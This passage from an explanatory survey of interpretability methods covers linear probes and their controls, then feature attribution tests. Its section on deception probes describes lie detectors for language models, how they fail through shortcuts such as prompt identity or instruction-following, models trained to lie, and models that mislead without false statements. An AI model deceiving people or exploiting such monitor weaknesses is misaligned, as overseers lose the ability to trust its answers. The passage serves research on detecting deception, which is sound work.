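Yes, because a high score shows only that something in a model's activations predicts the labels. It may be the identity of a word or the wording of a prompt instead of the property in the probe's name. Researchers noticed this early, and some of their controls closely resemble the ones that revealed the flaws in the analogy test.

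### How a linear probe works

To build a probe for parts of speech, researchers run a trained model on sentences whose words already have labels such as "noun" and "verb", and record the activations for each word at one layer. The model stays fixed while the probe learns. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write the linear version as

p = softmax(Ah + b)

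Here h is the vector of activations for one word, A is a matrix with one row for each label, and b is a list of constants. Ah + b gives every label a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Training adjusts A and b to minimise the sum of −log p(correct label) over the training examples.

With only two labels, such as true and false, the formula becomes

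p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

where w is a single vector and b a single number. The probability rises as the activations move along w, so a successful probe invites the same kind of claim as the king and queen example: the model stores truth as a direction.

Researchers score the probe on examples left out of training. They report either its accuracy or the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the measure behind the pairing consistency score. For a truth probe, AUROC compares the scores of true and false statements. Chance is again 0.5, and a value near 0 means the probe almost always scores false statements above true ones.

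### Recognising words instead of grammar

The offset method scored well on word pairs whose vectors were close for reasons unrelated to the relation. A probe can likewise score well by recognising words. The activations for "dog" resemble one another across sentences, and "dog" is nearly always a noun. A probe that learned a list of words with their usual part-of-speech tags would therefore do well even if the activations contained no grammatical information.

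In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) fitted probes to the activations of an untrained recurrent network with random weights. One probe predicted 45 part-of-speech tags, and the other predicted 1,327 finer tags that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. Probes on the untrained network scored within 3 percentage points of those on the best trained network for the first task and within 8 for the second.

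The untrained network's advantage depended on having plenty of labelled data. When Zhang and Bowman trained the probes on only 1% of the labelled sentences, the untrained network did worse than every trained network, and worse than a baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag regardless of the sentence. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes had been memorising combinations of neighbouring words. A further test supported this, because probes predicted a word's neighbours more accurately from the untrained network's activations than from those of any trained network.

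Hewitt and Liang turned the suspicion into a measurement. Their control task keeps the sentences and the activations but replaces the real labels with random ones, drawn once for each word in the vocabulary. If "dog" draws the label "adverb", every "dog" in the data is an adverb. A probe can only learn such labels by memorising them word by word. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

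selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They applied it to ELMo, a 2018 language model, with these results for part-of-speech tagging on its first layer:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

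The large probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one, so its higher accuracy on the real task is no evidence that it found more grammar. On a second task, which was to find the word that each word in a sentence depends on, the large probe scored 93.0% with random rules and 92.3% with real grammar.

Control tasks are still in use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will produce the right answer. Early activations succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another. This control follows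 the same logic as pairing consistency.

### Weak probes or strong ones?

Selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, and not everyone accepts that this is a virtue. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between the activations R and the labels T:

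I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about a label before seeing the activations, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average −log₂ p(correct label) is never lower than H(T | R), so a probe with a lower average always gives a closer estimate of it. On this view, it does not matter whether the activations encode grammar or the probe has learned the task, and memorisation is a legitimate part of knowing a language.

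Their argument implies, as they point out, that a perfect probe would reveal something about the language but nothing about what the model had learned. A language model almost always gives different sentences different activations, so such a probe could work out the sentence from the activations and the labels from the sentence. The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the text does. The same is true of an untrained network that also keeps sentences distinct.

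Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's activations with a baseline, fastText, a word embedding that gives each word the same vector in every sentence. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. The fastText vectors reduced it to 0.39 bits and BERT reduced it to 0.23. BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages tested. Most of what a part-of-speech probe finds is therefore available from the word alone, much as "dollars" could be found by taking the nearest neighbour of "dollar".

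Researchers continued to dispute how to control probes. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent controls. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity was misleading. A probe that works by prompting the language model reached 74.48% on random tags, which made it look unselective, but other tests indicated the opposite. Random labels attached to words are still related to the activations, because the activations encode which word is present.

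What Pimentel and colleagues left open was how to measure ease of extraction, meaning how readily a probe can get at the information. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed an answer. Suppose that two people both have the activations, but only one has the labels and wants to send them to the other in as few bits as possible. In the version they call the online code, the labels travel in blocks:

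1. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without compression.
2. Both people train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses that probe to compress the next block, which costs few bits if the probe predicts it well.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 with ever larger blocks until all the labels have arrived.

With K possible labels and t₁ labels in the first block, the total length is

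L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block of labels | activations, probe so far)

A probe that predicts well after a few examples gives a short code. One that has to memorise thousands of words gives a long code, even if it ends up equally accurate. Voita and Titov used a large probe on ELMo, the kind that had shown little selectivity:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
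|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors (layer 0) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| Layer 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| Layer 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

At layer 0, accuracy is higher for the random tags, but their code is much longer. Code length also separates trained networks from random ones more clearly than accuracy does. On a similar tagging task, a version of ELMo with random weights above its word vectors reached 95.7% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for the trained model, but its code was about 50% longer.

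The two controls give different answers about which layer of ELMo represents parts of speech better. Layer 1 is better by description length, but Hewitt and Liang found higher selectivity at layer 2 (31.4, compared with 26.0), although accuracy on the real task was slightly lower there. Selectivity is higher at layer 2 because words are harder to memorise from it, which does not mean that grammar is easier to read. Description length is the better measure for this comparison. Neither control can distinguish the intended property from another that always accompanies it, because the two properties would produce the same labels and the same code.

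### Information that the model has no use for

Even a probe that finds the right property doesn't show that the model uses it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one group only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task, and a comparison group on equally many pairs in mixed tenses.

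They then probed both groups for tense, a task where guessing would score 50%. For one type of network, the probe scored 82.93% on networks trained on mixed tenses and 82.79% on those trained on the past tense alone. Much of the tense information came from the GloVe vectors the networks started with. When the networks started with random word vectors, probe accuracy fell to around 63%, but was still about the same for both groups.

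Ravichander and colleagues used an artificial task in which a model had to decide whether two strings begin with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. The insertion had no bearing on the answer, yet a probe could detect it from the model's activations with accuracy well above chance. A failed probe can therefore be more informative than a successful one, because a model can hardly use information that its activations lack. Interventions, such as removing what the probe found, can test whether the model uses information that is present.

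### Easy truths

Much of the average score on the Google test set came from questions about capitals and inflections. Truth probes have a similar weakness, because researchers need statements they can label with certainty. These tend to be short, plain factual statements, in which truth correlates with many other properties.

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) rebuilt a probe by Azaria and Mitchell on the language model LLaMA. The researchers trained it on true and false statements about six topics, such as animals and cities, and tested it on a seventh, scientific facts. It classified 82.6% of the statements there correctly, which looks like good evidence of a general representation of truth.

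Levinstein and Herrmann then put "not" into the test sentences, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to 40.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing. When they added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy rose only to 52.6%. The probe had apparently learned something that coincides with truth in affirmative sentences. They list other properties it might have learned that ordinary training data could not rule out, such as "true and commonly believed" or "true or asserted in textbooks".

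Researchers have since learned to train on negated statements, but newer probes rely on other shortcuts. *False Sense of Security* (2025) compares probes that detect harmful requests with a naive Bayes classifier, which doesn't use a language model. The classifier counts words and short phrases in the request and estimates how typical they are of harmful and harmless texts. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and mostly exceeded 95%, which made it competitive with the probes.

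The probes may not rely on the same words, but with a baseline this high, their scores are weak evidence that the activations represent harmfulness. The same problem arose with plural nouns in the analogy test.

### Probes for deception

Deception probes are supposed to use a model's activations to flag its dishonest answers. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built several in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). For one, they placed the same scientific facts both after an instruction to be honest and after one to be dishonest, and trained the probe to tell the two cases apart. For another, they used stories in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone.

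von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested these probes and others on three language models. They prompted each model to play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 answers. Half came from the characters, and half were correct answers to the same questions by an ordinary assistant.

In this first version, every false answer follows a character prompt and every true answer follows the assistant prompt. A probe could get a perfect score by detecting only which prompt was used. To remove this shortcut, von Klinski and colleagues placed both true and false answers after the same character prompt. Linzen's ablated baselines instead measure how well a shortcut would score on its own.

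They also built a test in which the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction. A model has to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets. The answer with the correct sum, "(13)", uses round brackets, while "[11]" follows the instruction but gives the wrong sum.

The table gives each probe's AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. It includes the two Goldowsky-Dill probes and two others. Cooney and colleagues' probe reads the activations after the model answers "Did you lie?", and Cundy and Gleave trained theirs on honest and dishonest replies to identical prompts.

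| Probe | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Correct answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, stories | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Cooney | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Cundy and Gleave | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| von Klinski | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first Goldowsky-Dill probe and Cooney's probe fall below chance once the prompts are the same. Cundy and Gleave's probe hardly changes, probably because the prompt didn't reveal the label in its training data either. But it almost always ranks "[11]" above "(13)", which suggests that it partly tracks whether an answer follows instructions.

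For their own probe, von Klinski and colleagues added training examples in which the model had been told to answer incorrectly, so that an obedient answer was a false one. The probe's perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, since they designed the training data to remove obedience as a shortcut. Its 0.976 is better evidence because the characters and questions in that test were not in the training data. Von Klinski and colleagues expect other shortcuts to exist. On Gemma 4, Cooney's probe nearly passed all three of their tests for known shortcuts but scored only 0.171 with the shared character prompt.

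A defender of the older probes could object to the definition of a lie. When a model plays a flat-earther and calls the Earth flat, it may not be deceiving anyone, and it may be reasonable for a probe to track the character's belief. Von Klinski and colleagues count the answer as a lie because it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, and they justify this by the harm that false answers can do. The objection has some force against the results with character prompts, but it doesn't apply to the results with brackets, which involve no character.

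### Who decides what counts as deception?

Nobody disputes that Oslo is the capital of Norway, so the analogy test at least had reliable answers. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack such answers for strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They describe three obstacles:

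- A deceptive act may be a reflex. A model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice need not be trying to make Alice believe anything.
- A model that plays a deceptive character may simply be following instructions in a story.
- A prompt can change what the model treats as true, so that an answer that contradicts its usual one may be honest in that context.

If the labels mix these cases, a high score means only that the probe reproduces the mixture. One way to avoid this is to detect lies instead of deception. Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, takes this approach and defines a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false. According to von Klinski and colleagues, the benchmark showed that the Goldowsky-Dill probes can fail to generalise. Smith and colleagues consider detecting lies useful but insufficient, because researchers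 still have to establish what a model believes.

In *Did you lie*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) addressed that difficulty by training 13 models to lie and checking their written reasoning for evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said. Detectors worked better on more capable models when prompts told ordinary models to lie, but every detector based on activations or word probabilities did much worse when the lying came from training. An average dominated by prompted lies would have hidden this drop, just as the Google average hid the difference between capitals and currencies.

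*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) concludes from tests on ten deception datasets that no single probe will catch every kind of deception, and it recommends probes aimed at particular kinds. Some of its results come from running all the probes on a dataset and reporting the best score. Those scores show what an ideal choice of probe could achieve, and a user who doesn't know in advance which kind of deception they will face should expect lower ones.

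There is also evidence that a probe can find the property it is named after. *Rift* (2026) describes activations by their cosines with 48 shared reference examples, which makes different models comparable. A probe trained on Qwen then detected deception in Phi-3 and SmolLM2, two models from other families. It also worked across languages and across different ways of eliciting lies, so it probably doesn't just recognise one particular prompt. But a property such as following an instruction to deceive could transfer between models just as well, so the result does not settle what the shared direction represents.

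### What true/false pairs hide

Part-of-speech probes have no rule like the one that barred the input words from being answers in analogy tests. They can assign any of the 45 tags to any word, and every wrong tag counts as an error. Truth probes usually allow only two answers. They often learn from contrast pairs, which are two versions of a text that differ only in the answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".

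Contrast-consistent search, a method that Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, relies entirely on such pairs and needs no labels. It looks for a probe whose probabilities for the two versions, x⁺ and x⁻, add up to 1. For each pair, training minimises

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is 0 when the probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from assigning a probability of 0.5 to everything. The hope was that few properties other than a model's knowledge would behave so consistently.

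Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe trained with contrast-consistent search can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, suppose the probe gives 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version when a question contains the letter "z", and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is 0. The training objective therefore cannot distinguish this probe from one that has found truth.

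The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. To test whether it does, Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at distinguishing positive from negative reviews dropped to 50%, while many of them separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A probe trained with labels worked well in these experiments, so the activations still contained information about sentiment, but the pairs had not specified which information to extract.

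Levinstein and Herrmann got a similar result with factual sentences and their negations. The probes met their training objective almost perfectly but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. At the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.968 for affirmative sentences and 0.035 for negated ones, so it was mostly detecting the word "not".

Most of the newer truth and deception probes use labels, which removes this ambiguity. But their data contain only clear truths and falsehoods, or honest and dishonest replies, so testing on them doesn't show how a probe treats anything else. "France is hexagonal" is neither plainly true nor plainly false, and a model may have no information about some statements. A two-class probe has to put such cases in one class or the other, and a test that leaves them out misses the resulting errors. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) address this in *The Trilemma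 of Truth in Large Language Models* with a probe that has more than two classes.

Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some language models can reliably mislead without saying anything false. A perfect truth probe would correctly mark these answers as true, so anyone using it to detect deception would miss them. The probe could still score 100% on a test set containing only lies and honest answers.

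### Which faults recur?

Probes score higher by recognising words, much as the offset method scored higher because b and b* were close. Researchers have good controls for this that add little work. Random labels and an untrained network need no new data, and the online code only requires training the same probe repeatedly.

The most serious of the three faults for current truth and deception probes is testing on easy cases, where a shortcut gives the same answer as the property. A control with random labels doesn't detect this fault, because a shortcut such as obedience also predicts the real labels. Researchers have to think of each shortcut and build examples in which it predicts the wrong label, so a probe that passes the existing tests may still rely on a shortcut nobody has thought of.

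**The problem of restricted answers does not arise for probes that choose from a full set of labels, but true/false tests have a version of it.** The analogy rule removed wrong answers that the method would otherwise have given, whereas a true/false dataset leaves out cases where neither answer is right or the right answer is irrelevant.

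## Can a feature attribution look right without reflecting the model?

A feature attribution can highlight exactly what a person would expect and still contain almost no information about the model. Such an attribution is harder to detect than a misleading probe because researchers can check a probe's predictions against labels, but they have no list of correct attributions. Making one would require knowing what the model relied on.

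Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, imagine a network that learns to detect cancer in X-rays. Many of the images with cancer come from a specialist centre that prints a timestamp in the corner, so the network may learn to look for the timestamp. If it does, an attribution that highlights the tumour would be plausible, because it makes sense to a doctor, but not faithful, because it doesn't match what the network computes. A faithful attribution would highlight the timestamp, and the doctor might take it for a mistake.

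### How attribution methods score an input

Write f(x) for the model's score for its answer, such as the probability that a review is positive, and x_j for one of the numbers in the input. Some methods also need a baseline x̄, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. Most methods build on one of these quantities:

- The gradient, ∂f/∂x_j, is the rate at which the score changes when x_j changes slightly.
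- Integrated gradients, (x_j − x̄_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x_j dα, averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies it by the distance x_j has moved.
- Removal, f(x) − f(x without x_j), is the drop in the score when a neutral value replaces x_j.

Attribution methods can disagree even on a trivial model. Suppose f(x) equals x up to x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, because a small change in x doesn't change the output. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives 1, because the gradient is 1 on half of the path and 0 on the other half, and the average gradient (0.5) times the length of the path (2) is 1. Removing the input by setting x to 0 also gives 1, since the output drops from 1 to 0. All three results describe f correctly, so a disagreement between methods doesn't reveal which one to distrust.

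Two popular methods, SHAP and LIME, combine many removals. SHAP averages the effect of adding an input to many combinations of the others. LIME removes random sets of inputs and fits a linear formula to the results. In practice, users may get conflicting scores from different methods. In one film review from *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021), a gradient method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score of all the words, LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients gave it a middling one.

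### Maps that survive the loss of the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested saliency maps, which are feature attributions for images. A map that depends on what a network has learned should change when that learning is erased, so they replaced the weights of a trained photo classifier with random numbers, working from the output back to the input.

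- The maps from the plain gradient changed. So did those from GradCAM, which highlights larger regions using activations late in the network.
- The maps from Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, showed no change however many layers were random.
- With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had become random. The signs of the scores did not survive. The rank correlation with the original map, counting signs, fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

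A second test used networks trained on shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of these labels but did no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as though the network had learned to recognise it.

Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a fixed formula that marks sharp changes in an image. The edge detector uses no network or training data, yet its output looked strikingly similar to some of the maps.

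The edge detector outlines the bird without a classifier, much as ONLY-B found "dollars" without an offset, because in both cases the input already contains most of what a good-looking answer needs. The randomisation result is more damaging because a map that stays the same whatever the weights are cannot contain information about them, whereas a high ONLY-B score leaves open whether the offsets are parallel.

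### Is the randomisation check fair?

Critics have raised several objections to the check. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blame the choice of images. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so the maps for a random network and a trained one may both correctly highlight it.

Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the correct map should differ between networks. In one, each image held a digit and sometimes an added shape. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backprop highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and both maps looked different from the map for a random network. In another task, each image showed two photos side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended on only one of them. Guided Backprop highlighted the relevant photo,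 the espresso. The evidence is mostly example pictures, but it is enough to refute the claim that Guided Backprop never depends on the model. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the check against a random network, done carefully, may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, traced part of the effect to the multiplier x − x̄ in the integrated gradients formula. With a black baseline, this multiplier is the image itself. When they left it out, the similarity between the maps before and after randomisation fell by almost half. The problem largely disappeared on text. After they randomised a BERT model that classified film reviews, the new attributions had a typical cosine similarity near zero with the old ones, with or without the multiplier. Each word's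 score is a sum over hundreds of numbers with no visible pattern, so the input's structure mostly cancels out.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the scoring. The usual measure of similarity between two maps A and B contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of zero, so the factor is close to zero and the check gives them a nearly perfect result. A method can thus improve its score by being noisier, and plain gradients are known to be noisy.

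Their other objection concerns networks that are only partly random. Such a network can be written as g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower part, still trained, and g is the upper part, now random. If φ doesn't depend on a patch of lake in the background, neither does g(φ(x)), whatever g is. A faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after g is randomized, so the two maps should look similar. This objection doesn't apply to a map that stays the same after every layer has been randomized, because no trained φ is left.

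Binder and colleagues also found that Guided Backprop, which does badly on the randomisation check, clearly beat gradients and integrated gradients on a test that covers up parts of the image. The two tests rank the same methods in conflicting orders, so at least one of them measures something other than faithfulness. If a method's map never changes under randomisation, that is still a good reason to reject the method for a given task, provided that the correct map should change. Passing the randomisation check is little evidence that a method is faithful, because noise also passes.

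### Deleting what the map highlights

Tests that cover up or delete parts of the input start from a simple idea. If an attribution has found the important inputs, removing them should change the model's answer. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, use two standard scores, both of the form

f(x) − f(x after removal)

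The comprehensiveness test removes the top-ranked words, and a large drop is good. The sufficiency test keeps only those words, and a small drop is good.

The weakness is that removal creates inputs unlike anything the model saw in training. A photo with thousands of grey pixels may confuse a classifier simply because it looks unfamiliar. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested this with a network that classified 76.68% of ImageNet photos correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with an average colour. But new networks trained from scratch on photos damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task had therefore survived the removal, and the first network failed mainly because the images looked unfamiliar.

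Hase and colleagues explain why this also makes the scores of individual attributions unreliable. Suppose a model classifies single words as positive or negative, and the test removes a word by replacing it with a mask symbol. Every removal then produces the same input, the mask symbol alone, which never appeared in the training data. The model's output for that input depends largely on accidents such as its random initial weights, and every score depends on that output.

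Their remedy is to train the model on damaged texts as well, by adding a copy of each training example with the same label but most of its words removed at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points on six datasets and made the models more robust to missing words, by up to 22.9 points. Attributions then scored worse in many cases, with comprehensiveness falling by as much as 24 points for one method. The earlier scores had been high partly because unfamiliar inputs easily push an ordinary model's confidence to one extreme.

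Hase and colleagues also tested random search, which tries many random sets of words, up to a fixed computing budget, and keeps the set that scores best on the test. It beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, random search scored −1.5 on ordinary models, compared with 20.0 for LIME and 43.8 for integrated gradients, where lower is better. A negative score means that the model was more confident when given only the selected words than when given the full text. Only a more refined search, which improves a set of words step by step, consistently did better than random search. Both searches optimise the test score directly, so their better scores are evidence of faithfulness only if the test measures faithfulness.

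### Retraining changes the question

Hooker and colleagues designed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It uses an attribution method to rank the pixels in every image, replaces the top-ranked ones, trains new networks on the altered images and measures their accuracy. Accuracy should fall further when the ranking is better.

They ran the test on three image collections, removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels. Gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop all did worse than a random ranking at every level, and no better than an edge detector. Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the image, a method called SmoothGrad, didn't help. But squaring the gradients before averaging them, or taking their variance, beat the random ranking by a wide margin.

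The result is less decisive than it looks, because ROAR trains new networks instead of testing the one that the attributions describe. It therefore measures how much information about the label remains for a new network to use. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that relies on one of two equally informative features, with an attribution that correctly identifies that feature. After ROAR removes the first feature, the new network uses the second, accuracy stays the same, and the attribution fails the test even though it is correct.

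Hooker and colleagues' demonstration on artificial data contains the same ambiguity. Each example has 16 numbers that share a common source of noise, and only four of them also contain the signal that determines the label. A ranking that puts the other 12 first is, by their standard, the worst possible. Without retraining, accuracy drops soon after removal starts, which they take as a failure of the ordinary deletion test. With retraining, as in ROAR, accuracy doesn't drop until all 12 are gone. But a linear model trained on all 16 numbers gives weight to those 12, because they help it estimate the noise and subtract it. The ordinary test therefore correctly showed that the original model used them, even though ROAR showed that a new model could do without them.

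ROAR may also favour maps that mark whole objects. The two successful methods removed whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels, and a new network can fill those gaps using the neighbouring pixels. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) warns that ranking methods by ROAR alone can mislead, since the scores partly reflect the structure of the data. It recommends reporting each map's score together with how much the map varies from pixel to pixel.

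### Easy and hard shortcuts

Researchers can also train a model that must rely on something they have planted. Bastings and colleagues inserted made-up words into film reviews and labelled those reviews according to the words. Models trained on the altered reviews got almost 100% of such reviews right, while models trained on the original data got 50%. The first group must therefore have relied on the planted words, so a faithful attribution method should rank those words highest.

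There were several kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, a single word determines the label. In a harder one, two words appear together and their order determines the label. The table gives the share of planted words that each method ranked at the top for short film reviews. The LSTM is a type of recurrent network.

| Method | LSTM, one word | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one word | BERT, ordered pair |
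|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (size) | .95 | .51 | .99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | .92 | .29 | .31 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | .83 | .29 | .31 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00 | .85 | .98 | .77 |

On the LSTM, every method scores almost perfectly on the one-word shortcut, so that test is as uninformative as plural nouns were in the analogy test. The ordered pair does reveal differences between the methods, and the gradient's score drops to about half. On BERT, the ranking is nearly reversed, with the gradient scoring almost perfectly and gradient × input missing most of the planted words.

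Small choices in how a method is implemented also affect its score. Replacing the zero baseline with BERT's mask symbol raised integrated gradients' score from .29 to .71 on the one-word shortcut. Averaging the gradient's components instead of measuring its size cut the gradient method's score on BERT from .99 to about .4. Each figure comes from a single trained model, so small differences may be accidental, but a gap as large as .99 versus .29 is unlikely to be.

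Zhou and colleagues took more care to prevent the model from using anything else. They paired similar bird species, assigned the labels at random, and then altered the photos in one class, for example with a watermark, a blur or a shift in colour. Only the alteration could predict the label, so any network with high accuracy must have used it. Earlier tests had not randomised the labels. Zhou and colleagues examined one in which the background of each photo matched the animal, and found that a network could reach high accuracy from the animal alone. The attribution that the test treated as correct might therefore have been wrong.

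About 70 of their 100 networks exceeded 95% accuracy, and nearly all the attribution for these should have fallen inside the altered region. SHAP came closest, placing an average of 69% of its attribution inside regions that covered 40% of the image. It did much better on watermarks than on other alterations, and a watermark's presence was easier to detect than its absence. A user who tried SHAP only on watermarks would trust it too much.

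They also tested attention weights, which some researchers read as attributions because they control how much each word contributes to a network's summary of a text. In a set of beer reviews, the only clue to the label was whether the articles were "a" or "the". The network labeled more than 97% of the reviews correctly, but articles received 8.6% of the attention, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

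### What the impossibility theorems rule out

The planted tests leave open whether some better-designed method would work everywhere. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large family of methods cannot. The family includes SHAP and integrated gradients, and its members have two properties that people usually count as virtues. A method is complete if its attributions φ_j add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline:

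Σ φ_j = f(x) − E[f(baseline)]

It is linear if, whenever a model simply adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's attribution depends only on its own function.

Completeness can force a method to give the same attribution for two models that respond to an input in opposite ways. Suppose each model has one input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. Model A is f(x) = x. Model B rises from 0 with a slope of 3 until x = 0.5, then falls with a slope of −1 to reach 1 at x = 1. Both models have f(1) − f(0) = 1, so any complete method must give the input an attribution of 1 in both. Yet a small increase in x from 1 raises the output of model A and lowers that of model B.

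The theorem generalises this example. A user wants to tell two kinds of behaviour near x apart, such as "rising" and "falling", using only the attribution. Call the user's worst-case chance of recognising the first kind specificity and that of recognising the second kind sensitivity. Then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss already achieves 0.5 + 0.5. The proof assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of x that the user is asking about, and that the set of possible models includes functions that bend, as model B does. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second assumption.

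The theorem concerns the worst case, so a method could still work on the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight standard datasets by changing one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and recording how the model's output changed. In almost every experiment, SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing at predicting both which way the output would move and whether it would move much. Gradients and LIME sometimes did far better on tabular data, but on images no method beat guessing by much.

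SHAP and integrated gradients explain how an output differs from the baseline, and they do so correctly in the example above. But people also use them to answer the local question. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that interpreted near-zero Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

The gradient reliably shows whether a sufficiently small change matters, and most methods give the right answer for linear models. A user can also test the model directly by changing the input many times and observing the output. For ten inputs and a model whose output changes no faster than its input, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect more than 90% of the cases in which a 5% change in the input moves the output by over 1%, with no false alarms.

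*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the inputs are collinear, meaning they carry overlapping information. Equally accurate models may then rely on different inputs, so a ranking faithful to one model will be wrong for another.

### Attribution in language models today

Researchers still judge attribution methods for language models largely by deletion. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), a typical example, tests a new method on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 by altering the top-ranked parts of the prompt and tracking how fast the model's score for its answer falls. The new method won all 40 comparisons on two datasets, by 11% on average, and the paper concludes that it better captures the models' causal reasoning. The wins show that the method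 is better at finding text whose loss changes the output. The stronger conclusion depends on whether a prompt with missing text is as far from Llama 3's training data as a photo with grey pixels was from an image classifier's, which the score doesn't measure.

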